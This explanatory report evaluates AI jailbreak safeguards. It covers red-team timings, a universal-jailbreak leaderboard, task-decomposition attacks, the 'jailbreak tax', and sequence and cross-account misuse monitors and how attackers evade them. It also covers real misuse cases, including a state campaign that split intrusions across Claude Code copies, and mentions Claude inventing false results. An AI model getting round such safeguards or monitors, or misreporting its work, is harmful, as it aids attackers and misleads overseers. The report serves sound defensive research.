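The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does this work for several companies. In February 2026, after two years of posing as attackers, UK AISI reported that its testers had jailbroken every model they had tried, although some safeguards now took more time and expertise to break. It also reported that an automated search had found universal jailbreaks for two deployed defences, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The search took months to develop and ran on accounts exempt from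 bans. Since UK AISI has always succeeded eventually, the useful information is how long its testers took and how much their jailbreak covered.

### Six hours on GPT-5.5

In April 2026, UK AISI tested the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and its experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. OpenAI reported that the jailbreak drew forbidden content on every malicious cyber request the company had supplied, including in agent tasks with many turns. That would count as universal under almost any threshold for breadth. OpenAI's summary doesn't give the number of requests or the level of detail in the answers, so readers can't compare the result with Anthropic's requirement that answers have half the detail of an unguarded model's.

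OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI couldn't check whether the final version stopped its attack because the version OpenAI sent had a configuration problem. The launch version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that OpenAI had verified from the work of other outside red-teamers. However, no outside tester had confirmed that it would block a variation on the six-hour jailbreak.

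### Two accounts of the Fable 5 test

Two months later UK AISI tested the cyber safeguards of Claude Fable 5, and published accounts of the result seem to conflict. CNAS wrote that UK AISI had a jailbreak within hours and had extended it to agent tasks within days. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that no outside organisation had found a universal jailbreak for long agent tasks. Both accounts rest on the same short statement by UK AISI, which Anthropic printed in the model's *System Card* (2026).

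According to that statement, testers took a few hours to develop a jailbreak that drew answers to single questions about offensive cyber work, such as finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days of work, the jailbreak "sometimes enabled multiple steps" of malicious tool use in agent tasks, but the testers couldn't reliably get the model to complete a long task. They were still modifying the attack when Fable 5 launched.

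Anthropic doesn't explain why it left this jailbreak out of its count, but the reason follows from its definitions. In the system card, a task-specific jailbreak lets the model complete one particular cyber task, and a universal one unblocks "most or all cyber tasks simultaneously". Anthropic's test tasks were whole jobs, such as exploiting a flaw, writing ransomware or compromising a target system, and some required long interactions. A jailbreak that gets the model to answer questions and complete some steps of a job doesn't unblock most jobs.

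CNAS is right about the speed, but its summary omits that the extension to agent tasks was partial. Anthropic's statement is accurate by its own definition, but it could easily lead a reader to conclude that UK AISI had found very little. UK AISI might have called the single-question jailbreak universal under the definition in its February paper, which required success on a range of unseen questions. Its statement about Fable 5 doesn't use the word "universal" or give the number of questions covered.

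Anthropic sets the bar at whole tasks, and trained its cyber classifiers mainly on examples of long agent tasks, because in its view these make widespread abuse possible. That reasoning fits an attacker who wants the model to do the work, but it fits less well for a skilled intruder who needs only two or three answers, since the jailbreak that took a few hours might be enough.

UK AISI warned against comparing the six hours for GPT-5.5 with the two days or more for Fable 5. The Fable 5 results were interim, the testing window was short, and the team had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks, so it said the time spent was neither a measure of relative robustness nor directly comparable with its other tests. The outcomes are more informative than the hours. The GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked on every request, including in agent tasks, while the Fable 5 jailbreak had not reliably completed a long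 task by launch day.

In the system card, Anthropic said it did not think its classifiers were perfect but expected them to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. In UK AISI's test, they held up that long for complete agent tasks but only a few hours for single questions.

### Other searches on the Fable 5 safeguards

Most of the other outside testers, along with participants in the public bounty of about 1,000 hours, attacked a version of Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. Anthropic believes the two systems are close, but part of the safeguard reads a model's internal activity and has to be trained separately for each model. The private contest on Fable 5 itself received only 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded.

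Trajectory Labs came closest to a serious result. It found a strategy that got the guarded Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser, using custom software and repeated attempts. The team had developed the strategy against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. The team also found jailbreaks for several simpler tasks, but none worked on other tasks. It then spent roughly five more days applying the technique behind UK AISI's automated search and found no universal jailbreak, though it had some success with single questions.

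The other results are weaker evidence. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get the model to create ransomware and failed. By the estimate used for the bounties, this is little evidence about jailbreaks that take more than about seven hours to find. ALICE couldn't get the model to complete any of the assigned tasks. A partner that Anthropic doesn't name tried 30 public jailbreaks on single harmful questions, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. UK AISI got answers to such questions within hours, so a model can resist a list of public jailbreaks and still fail against people who adapt their attacks to it.

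Anthropic also built an automated red-teamer from a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without refusal training. In each run it tried to get a target model to complete a short cyber task. It had up to 400 turns, could go back and retry after a block, and could split the task into smaller pieces. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. The older models could usually do the tasks, so the low figure for Fable 5 reflects the safeguards and not a lack of ability. Anthropic doesn't consider the 5% a significant weakness, since some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses.

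Long tasks may be harder to jailbreak because they give classifiers more to recognise. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on an exploit-writing test without attempting a jailbreak, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, after 27 turns on average. 10a Labs similarly found that the classifiers detected the overall pattern, not just risky words, once enough pieces had appeared. But with an average of 27 turns, the model often did a good deal of work before the classifiers flagged a run, and the results don't show how useful that unfinished work would be to an attacker.

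The system card also gives an idea of how much capability an attacker would gain from a complete jailbreak. On most interfaces, Opus 4.8 answers the Fable 5 requests that the classifiers block, so the relevant uplift is the gap between the two models. In a test that asked models to turn known Firefox flaws into working exploits, the unguarded version of Fable 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%.

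### FAR.AI's leaderboard

UK AISI adapts its attacks to one model at a time, which makes comparison between models difficult. In July 2026 FAR.AI instead ran the same attacks against the leading models of four companies. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online communities. They adapted many of them because developers tend to block exact copies of public prompts. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so the team tested 1,000 combinations that a program chose at random and 500 that one experienced red-teamer put together.

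The query set had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half asked for specific technical information that has little legitimate use, whatever reason the user gives. The other half were less technical and stated the harmful purpose openly. Experts in weapons and cybersecurity reviewed the technical half and disagreed most about the chemical and explosives requests, some of which might have legitimate uses.

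Testing every combination on every request would have been impractical, so a combination had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests in a domain to reach the second stage, and on at least 12 of 24 new ones to reach the third. In the third stage, Timm and colleagues counted it as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 54 (75%) of all 72 requests. The first two stages probably eliminated few good candidates. If a combination works on 75% of requests and its successes are independent, it has about a 97% chance of passing the first stage.

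| Model | Universal among 1,000 random combinations | Universal among 500 expert combinations | Total | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

A combination counted as a success if it was universal in at least one of the five domains. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations succeeded, compared with about 6% of the random ones. The expert's jailbreaks were also more likely to work in three or more domains. But the expert and the random search had their highest success rates in the same domains, so expertise mostly produced better attacks on the same weaknesses.

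Many of the 448 jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 share techniques, so they aren't all separate flaws, but they still give an attacker many jailbreaks to choose from. Because an attacker needs only one, the difference between 249 and 448 hardly matters compared with the difference between 249 and none.

### What the dollar figures measure

The $58 and $278 figures are what the testers spent on random combinations, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. The same calculation gives $24 for cyber requests on Grok 4.5, the lowest cost of any domain for that model. Timm and colleagues also modelled an attacker who tries each combination on eight requests, tests the promising ones on about a hundred, and stops at the first universal jailbreak. Under this method, which gives less weight to near-duplicates, the cost on Grok 4.5 is $102 for chemical requests and $206 for cyber requests, which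 makes cyber the most expensive of the four domains where the random search succeeded. The four companies' models rank in the same order under both methods, but a developer deciding which domain to fix first could reach opposite conclusions depending on the method.

FAR.AI's announcement described the $58 as enough for an attack that works in every domain tested. The technical report doesn't support this, since it counts jailbreaks that work in any one domain and found none for biology on Grok 4.5.

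For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak, so they calculated a lower bound on the cost of finding one. If none of 1,000 random combinations is universal, then at 95% confidence no more than about 3 in 1,000 of all the combinations are. An attacker choosing at random would then have to try more than 330 on average, at an estimated cost of $14,200. A larger search that found nothing would have given a higher bound, so the figure depends on the size of the search as well as on the models. It doesn't apply to attackers who use other methods, and it leaves out the cost of building the tools and the risk of losing an account.

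### How far the counts can be trusted

Timm and colleagues used three automated graders and counted an answer as a success only if all three agreed that it met their criteria. On 600 answers that humans had also labeled, the graders wrongly accepted 2.3% of the failed attempts and missed 23.6% of the real successes, so the success counts are probably too low.

The error was largest in biology, where the graders missed a third of the real successes. If those misses were spread evenly, a technique that worked on every biology request would score only 67%, below the 75% threshold. The misses can't have been that evenly spread, because FAR.AI found ten universal biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3. Still, finding none on Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence that SpaceXAI fixed the problem than it appears.

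Timm and colleagues argue that these errors don't affect the comparison between companies. Their check supports this for Grok and Gemini, where the miss rates were similar. They couldn't measure a miss rate for Claude or GPT because reviewers found no real successes in 100 answers from an earlier Claude model and 100 from GPT-5.5. This is good evidence that successes against those models were rare.

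Timm and colleagues also recalculated the costs with thresholds from 60% to 90%, and the ranking of the models stayed the same. So the exact definition of "universal" matters less when some models fail hundreds of times and others not at all. It matters most for a model close to the threshold, such as one on which a technique works for half of the requests.

FAR.AI also uses this collection of attacks to define the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model fails if any known or easily found version of these jailbreaks can reliably get it to give usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyber attacks. The standard requires only defences that are publicly described and already in use at more than one company, so FAR.AI argues that a developer whose model fails could have prevented the failure with better engineering. The standard is designed to identify models whose safeguards are behind those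 of their competitors, so passing it doesn't show that a model's safeguards are secure.

The universality criterion is sensible here because we can conclude that a model with 448 universal jailbreaks has weak safeguards without settling how many narrow jailbreaks equal a universal one. FAR.AI also points out that an attacker refused by one model can try another, so the weakest capable model affects everyone's risk.

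### No jailbreaks and many jailbreaks on the same model

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in its test. But UK AISI had jailbroken GPT-5.5 in six hours, and it did much the same with GPT-5.6.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that before the model's July release, the company used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 years of one chip's time, on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. The security vendor Penligent reports from the same card that UK AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks worked in long agent tasks, including finding flaws and developing exploits, and apparently didn't lower the model's scores on public tests of hacking skill. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and took measures against them before release.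 UK AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar jailbreaks.

The results differ partly because of timing. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of 13 July, after OpenAI had responded to UK AISI's reports. It tested GPT-5.5 two weeks earlier, about two months after UK AISI did, and OpenAI had updated that model's safeguards by then too.

FAR.AI also fixed its prompts in advance and left out methods that adapt an attack to the target model's answers. Timm and colleagues explain that such methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models but cost too much to run across so many combinations. Their tests covered only chats, with at most a few scripted follow-up messages, whereas UK AISI's jailbreaks for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 worked in agent tasks.

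FAR.AI's result is more relevant to whether a novice could break GPT-5.6 Sol with techniques found online. UK AISI's is more relevant to what a skilled group could do if it spent days on one model, though UK AISI's testers have more experience and better access than most criminals. A company could truthfully quote either result, but only UK AISI's shows that a universal jailbreak existed.

### The chance of a break within one attempt

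Gray Swan, the security company that ran the Fable 5 bounty with Anthropic, tests models with attacks it gathers in public contests. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a model's safeguards break within one attempt, separately for chemical and biological weapons, but does not address whether the attacks are universal. By December 2026 it had published these figures for 54 models, including three released in November.

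| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Unlike FAR.AI's count, this measure can rank models that have no known universal jailbreak. It also includes narrow jailbreaks, which a search for universal ones misses. But a real attack involves many attempts. If attempts were independent, 50 attempts at a chemical request would have about a 51% chance of at least one break on GPT-6.2 Astra and 95% on Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker repeats what has worked and drops what hasn't.

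Like any success rate, it also doesn't show whether the breaks come from many attacks that each work occasionally or from a few that always work, which would be universal jailbreaks under FAR.AI's rule.

Gray Swan's contest in November 2026 had the same limitation. The break rate per attempt across 24 models ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. This 38-fold spread shows that the safeguards differ greatly, whichever criterion an evaluator prefers.

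Anthropic changed its wording for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, reporting that it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". Breadth is only one part of a jailbreak's severity. UK AISI didn't get to test the model before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The UK AISI team had found a jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours.

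## Controlled experiments on split tasks

Decomposition doesn't involve a jailbreak that researchers can count, so they measure how much a guarded model helps a weaker model that has no safeguards. They collect harmful tasks that the guarded model refuses and the weaker model can't do, then count how many the two models complete together. The uplift is the gain over the weaker model's score on its own.

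### A strong model and a weak one

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, ran this kind of experiment on models that companies have since replaced. One task was to write a working program with a deliberate security hole. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, nearly always refused and succeeded on none of the 300 examples. Llama 2 70B, which anyone can download, usually tried but succeeded on only 2%. Together they succeeded on 43%, with Claude doing the difficult but harmless part and Llama doing the easy but harmful part.

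Splitting a task can help a model even without a partner, so Jones and colleagues also had each model do both parts itself. Llama reached 3% and Claude Opus stayed at 0%, so nearly all of the gain came from combining them. Other pairs gained less. Mistral 7B succeeded on 24% alone and 50% with Opus, and Mixtral 8x7B went from 25% to 31%. In a second test, on 130 requests for hacking scripts, the weak model had to decide which harmless questions to ask. The best pair succeeded on 22%, compared with 11% for its weak model alone.

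GPT-4 graded the programs, and its mistakes could explain a rise from 25% to 31%, but hardly one from 3% to 43%. The experiment doesn't show that splitting a task was easier than breaking the safeguards, because Jones and colleagues made only weak attempts to jailbreak Claude.

### Splitting compared with jailbreaking

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, compared the two routes on the same questions. They had to write new questions because Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused fewer than 0.1% of those in WMDP, the public set about hazardous knowledge. From 4,800 machine-written candidates, they kept the 50 biology questions on which three strong models agreed, which Claude refused, and which two small open models usually got wrong.

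The attacker in this experiment was a program that used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and could send the guarded model 12 requests per question. The table shows the share of questions the attacker got right by asking directly, by using the best of four jailbreak methods, and by splitting the question with the team's improved method.

| Guarded model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak method | Split question |
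|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 47% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% | 67% | 66% |
| o3 | 31% | 57% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 89% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 1% | 19% | 51% |

GPT-5 was by far the safest of these models when judged by jailbreaks, but only about level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much older model, when judged by split questions. It answered 1% of the original questions and 48% of the sub-questions, so whatever made it hard to jailbreak gave much less protection against splitting. This is strong evidence for the critics of the universality criterion, because a test that counted only jailbreaks would have ranked the models wrongly for an attacker who splits tasks.

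Brown and colleagues found that splitting a question did worse than asking it directly when the model would answer it. That helps explain why jailbreaks beat splitting on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused less. The attacker gains most from splitting when the guarded model resists all other attacks.

The questions were multiple-choice with four options, so guessing would score 25% on average, and GPT-5's 51% is about 26 points above that. With only 50 questions, the standard error is about 7 points, so the gap between 46% and 51% could be due to chance, but the gap between 19% and 51% is very unlikely to be.

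The choice of baseline is a bigger problem, because two of the three strong models whose agreement defined the right answers were DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3, which anyone can download. An attacker could have run either one and gotten the same answers. The experiment therefore shows that permitted answers from a guarded model can help a much weaker one, but not that GPT-5 supplied anything an attacker couldn't get elsewhere.

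### Training a weak model on permitted answers

An attacker can also use permitted answers to train an open model, which then works without the guarded one. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, tested this on eight chemical weapons tasks that Anthropic had used to test its classifiers. They measured how much of the gap between the open model and an unguarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet the training closed:

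gap recovered = (trained model − open model) / (unguarded Claude − open model)

Training Llama 3.3 70B on Claude's answers to harmless chemistry questions recovered 39% of the gap. As baselines, training the same model on its own answers or on chemistry textbooks recovered little or made the model worse. The source of the answers mattered more than the safeguards did. Training on answers from the newer Claude Opus 4 recovered 71% of the same gap.

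Anthropic's classifiers blocked 99.92% of the first set of harmless questions. The team then wrote a different harmless set that got through, and a model trained on the answers recovered 49%, about the same as with answers from an unguarded model. In a separate comparison, training on openly harmful answers recovered 51% and training on harmless ones 34%, so restricting an attacker to harmless answers reduced the benefit by about a third. Answers from other sciences, such as biology, recovered 17% or less. Kaunismaa and colleagues read this as somewhat encouraging for defenders, because blocking a narrow band of harmless chemistry might be enough. Doing so would also block chemists with legitimate questions in that band.

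### What a jailbreak does to the answers

Decomposition gets its answers from a model that is working normally. A jailbroken model may not be. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how much accuracy a jailbreak costs. Since few people can judge whether a weapon recipe is correct, they used school mathematics and multiple-choice biology, where the right answers are known, and made models treat these subjects as forbidden. They instructed or trained Llama models to refuse them. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded ordinary sums so that they seemed to be about bombs or drug dealing. Then they applied eight kinds of jailbreak and calculated

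tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy

Jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions the model answered, so a refusal doesn't count as a wrong answer. A tax of 0 means the jailbroken model is as accurate as it was without the refusals, and a tax of 1 means it is never right.

Some jailbreaks barely reduced the model's accuracy, while others cut it by up to 92% in mathematics. A jailbreak's success rate was a poor predictor of how much accuracy the model lost. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, two methods got past the refusals more than 99% of the time and reduced accuracy by up to 26%.

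Newer Claude models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, applied 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, to five Claude models on five science tests, mostly in biology. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 at its longest reasoning setting lost 7.7%. Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit from capability among three sizes of Llama. The choice of jailbreaks may explain the difference, because 19 of the 28 disguise the text in a code, and weaker Claude models often failed to decode it.

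Anthropic also ran the technique behind UK AISI's automated search against its own deployed classifiers. On the three models that had these classifiers, 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts got through. Accuracy fell by less than 5%, and by only about 2% on Opus 4.6 with the longest reasoning. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely, in a safety case, on jailbreaks lowering the quality of a model's answers.

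The tax hasn't disappeared, though, and it was larger on the test that needed the most reasoning (21.8% on average across the models) than on the one that mostly needed recall (12.0%). In a preliminary test on an agent task, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by 40% on average. All five main tests were multiple-choice. For each jailbreak, the team reported the best result from ten ways of asking, and a novice might not find the best one.

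Even a small jailbreak tax can matter in a long project. Suppose a model gets 95% of steps right without a jailbreak, and a project needs ten correct steps in a row. The chance of getting all ten is 0.95^10, or 60%. A tax of 7.7% lowers it to 27%, and a tax of 33.1% lowers it to 1%. An attacker who can recheck steps will do better.

These results support the claim, made by defenders of the universality criterion, that many narrow jailbreaks are less useful than they seem if each one degrades the model's answers. But the strongest known universal jailbreaks no longer degrade answers much, so when one appears, a developer can't rely on that degradation as a second line of defence.

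These findings also give the critics some support. Someone with several narrow jailbreaks can use whichever one harms the answer to each question least. Someone who splits the task avoids the jailbreak tax entirely but loses some accuracy from the splitting. None of these studies measured both losses on the same tasks with a current model, so it's unclear which approach now gives better answers.

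### Monitors that read requests together

The main reply to decomposition is that a developer can judge requests together instead of one at a time. Each extra sub-question an attacker asks then gives a monitor more evidence.

Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed a monitor of this kind in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025). It rereads the conversation as it grows and judges what the requests would accomplish together. Their test set includes 582 harmful agent tasks, each split into three to thirteen harmless-looking requests, and 583 harmless sequences for comparison. They found that mixing in unrelated harmless requests made the attacks harder to recognise.

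Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, turned these sequences into full conversations with an AI agent and tested 17 monitor set-ups, including the sequential one. They scored each monitor on how well it ranked harmful conversations above harmless ones, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. Monitors that judged the agent's actions as well as the content of the messages reached 0.95 on split tasks.

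That score ignores when the alarm comes. In one example, the agent first commits to a harmful act, sending a phishing email, at message 25 and completes its goal at message 68. An alarm at message 1 would interrupt honest work as often as harmful work, and one at message 71 would come too late. Pramod and colleagues therefore gave a monitor credit only if its first alarm came between the first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal. By this measure, every monitor did poorly on split tasks. The test also allowed false alarms on up to 10% of harmless conversations, far more than a company could accept if each alarm ended a conversation.

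Results vary greatly with the attacks. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a monitor that reread the conversation after every turn caught 12% of successful jailbreaks but flagged 15% of clean conversations, which is worse than flagging at random.

An attacker can also start a new conversation for each question, so a monitor may need to track each user rather than each conversation. Brown and colleagues (2025) first trained a small classifier to recognise harmful prompts one at a time. It scored 0.89 on jailbreak prompts but only 0.76 on split questions, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. They then had a larger model read the 30 most suspicious prompts from each user's history together, which raised that model's score on split questions from 0.71 to 0.86. Attackers could still considerably increase false alarms by sending many harmless queries alongside the harmful ones.

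### Several accounts and several companies

An attacker can next spread the pieces of a task across many accounts, and each piece can look ordinary. The benchmark in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) splits 253 harmful agent tasks into about six parts each. Three safety classifiers given the parts one at a time rated about 97% of them harmless.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built both an attack of this kind and a defence in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. A weaker open model, gpt-oss-120b, directed several copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 that each saw only a fragment of the job. The tasks were difficult security-contest puzzles whose solutions a program can check. The open model solved none of them alone and 37% to 40% when directing the others. At modest false-alarm rates, an ordinary monitor caught nearly every attack that split the task within one conversation,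 but only about 20% of those that spread it across several.

The defence groups similar requests from different accounts as they arrive. When a group looks suspicious enough, a language model reads the related conversations together and decides whether to refuse the latest request. About 99% of traffic skips this review and sees almost no delay. The team hid attacks among ordinary coding and web conversations and compared the defence with a monitor that reads one conversation at a time.

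| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor reads | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | one conversation | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | related conversations across accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | one conversation | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | related conversations across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |

Reading across accounts helps only modestly, and performance falls as traffic grows. Real services have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. A false-alarm rate of 1.5% would mean wrongly refusing 15,000 of every million harmless conversations, so a developer couldn't close accounts based on these alarms alone. The harmless traffic came largely from coding and web tasks. Customers who do legitimate security work probably look much more like attackers, so the false-alarm rate for them could be higher.

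Six red-teamers then attacked the monitor for two months with full knowledge of how it worked. It caught all 29 sessions that split a task within one conversation and 82% of the 644 that tried to deceive the monitor. It also caught ordinary jailbreak attempts more often as related activity built up, because people who look for jailbreaks try variations of the same idea from different accounts. This supports Anthropic's claim that searching for a new bypass gives the developer chances to notice the attacker. The red-teamers could delay the alarm by making related requests look unrelated. Brown and colleagues changed the design in response, but they say a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

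Sun and colleagues got a more pessimistic result when they tested ten monitoring policies against attackers whose accounts the provider can't link. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or blocked more than the allowed 1% of harmless requests. Brown and colleagues' attackers sent similar-looking requests that the monitor could group, whereas Sun and colleagues mixed the attacks with honest requests for exactly the same pieces of work. Real traffic probably lies between these two cases, and where it lies depends on how unusual the harmful pieces are.

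Each of these monitors reads the traffic of only one service. If an attacker divides thirty questions evenly among three companies, each company sees only ten, and the model that plans the work and assembles the answers may run on the attacker's own computer, where no company can see it. Companies would have to share evidence about users to close this gap, which would raise privacy problems even if they were willing. Sequence monitoring is therefore a good defence against an attacker who relies on one company and a few accounts, as many novices may, but a weaker one against an organised group.

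### How far the results carry over

The experiments use substitutes for harmful projects. A biology quiz does not test laboratory work, and a hacking contest puzzle does not test whether someone could break into a company whose staff are watching the network. Researchers can check whether a puzzle solution works, but in chemistry and biology they have to rely on a grader to judge whether a written procedure would succeed.

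Kaunismaa and colleagues tested grading methods by having a model insert realistic mistakes into good chemical procedures and checking whether the scores dropped. Anthropic's method for grading its 2025 classifier tests, which counts how many expected technical details appear, detected only 10.5% of the mistakes. Their own method, in which a language model compares two procedures part by part, detected 50.9%. Chemical weapons experts also compared 120 pairs of answers to four of the tasks. Their preferences agreed with the new method 88% of the time and with the counting method 75% of the time. Always choosing the longer answer matched the experts' preferences 72% of the time.

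The counting method also undervalued correct work. Published procedures that experts had checked contained about 40% of the expected details, no more than Llama's answers did, while Claude's answers contained 82%. A grader like this can give credit to a fluent answer that contains a fatal error and mark down a correct one that is written differently. This flaw also weakens the results of the prize contests that used the counting method.

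The attackers in these experiments were researchers, not the novices of Anthropic's threat model. They designed the methods for splitting the tasks and in some cases trained models to carry them out. Kaunismaa and colleagues' attacker has to know how to train a 70-billion-parameter model and pay for the computing time. A novice would need someone else to build these tools, but using a public tool takes much less skill than making one.

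The tests are biased in the opposite direction for a trained chemist or an experienced intruder, because they understate what such a person could do. The planner in the 2025 biology test was a seven-billion-parameter model that couldn't answer the questions itself and had to guess which sub-questions would help. A skilled person would need fewer questions and would leave less evidence for a monitor.

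## What observed misuse shows

In the experiments, researchers play the attacker. Developers have also published accounts of people they caught misusing their models, which give some idea of the methods real attackers choose.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-documented case is a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group sponsored by the Chinese state, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

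The group used a jailbreak and decomposition to get help from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. For the jailbreak, the group's members claimed to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences. For the decomposition, they built software that split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking a stolen password, and gave the jobs to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the copies weren't given the overall purpose.

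The safeguards failed if any successful jailbreak counts, but it is unknown whether the story was a universal jailbreak, because Anthropic published no test of it on a fixed list of harmful requests. The story worked for tasks as different as mapping networks and sorting stolen data, which suggests that it was quite broad. It might still have failed on a blunt request to rob a named company, but the group split up the work and so didn't need to make one. The safeguards could therefore have scored well on a test made up of blunt requests while the campaign was under way.

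The campaign gives more support to Anthropic's argument that serious misuse needs sustained help. At its peak it sent thousands of requests, several per second, and this sustained activity triggered detection, but only after some of the intrusions had succeeded. Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and using it, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. The group relied mostly on open-source hacking tools, so Claude added speed and scale rather than new methods. Claude also invented some results, including passwords that didn't work, and the operators were slowed down by having to check its claims.

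### What attackers do when a model refuses

Other attackers also split their work. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian group that built spyware to use against people in Iran. It refused less consistently when the group divided the work into harmless-looking web-development tasks and spread them over later, smaller sessions, as Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) acknowledges. When ChatGPT refused a Russian-speaking malware developer's direct requests, the developer asked for "building-block code" and probably assembled it elsewhere, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025).

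The table covers these two cases and four more from Anthropic's 2026 report.

| Case | How the actor got help | Requests | How the company noticed | What the model contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking malware developer | asked for permitted pieces of code | number not given; a few accounts | not explained | nothing unavailable from public sources, by OpenAI's account |
| Iranian spyware group | split the work across sessions | number not given; 16 small organisations, each with one operator | not explained | spyware and fake login pages |
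| Weapons engineers in Yemen | hid the purpose and split the work | number not given | internal investigation | guidance software for a rocket whose test apparently failed |
| Analyst linked to Chinese police | asked again after a refusal | number not given | not explained | a plan naming ten citizens to "control" |
| French-speaking hacktivist | used stolen customer credentials | a month of activity | not explained | help breaking into at least 14 of 42 targets |
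| Dating-app studio in China | wrote an ordinary role-play prompt | 2.36 million messages in two weeks | not explained | more than 4,700 fake personas |

Only the police analyst's case looks like a plain narrow jailbreak, in which rewording one refused request was enough. The dating apps needed no bypass because no single conversation revealed the fraud. The developer did not report a universal jailbreak in any of the six cases.

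Outsiders can't tell how many of these actors' requests were blocked. Anthropic could publish a rough count of refused and answered requests for each case without helping anyone copy the attack.

The hacktivist's method weakens the premise that closing accounts makes failed attempts a serious setback for attackers. This person searched public software packages for the secret keys that companies' programs use to access a model, then switched between many stolen keys so that the attacks blended in with the owners' normal traffic. An attacker with many such keys loses little when the developer blocks one.

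Splitting a task takes some skill, and OpenAI noted that many of the Russian-speaking developer's prompts required deep knowledge of Windows. But Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. This case agrees with Sun and colleagues' finding that a person doesn't always need expertise to assemble a working program.

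Frontier Enterprise's *Chinese, Iranian hackers keep using AI to boost activities, says Google* reports that the Chinese group APT31 also used a false identity, prompting Gemini with the persona of a cybersecurity expert. Google's threat analysts had not yet seen state-backed hackers gain breakthrough capabilities. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described the benefit to hackers as higher productivity in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development. Three months later, Google announced that it had for the first time caught an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop.

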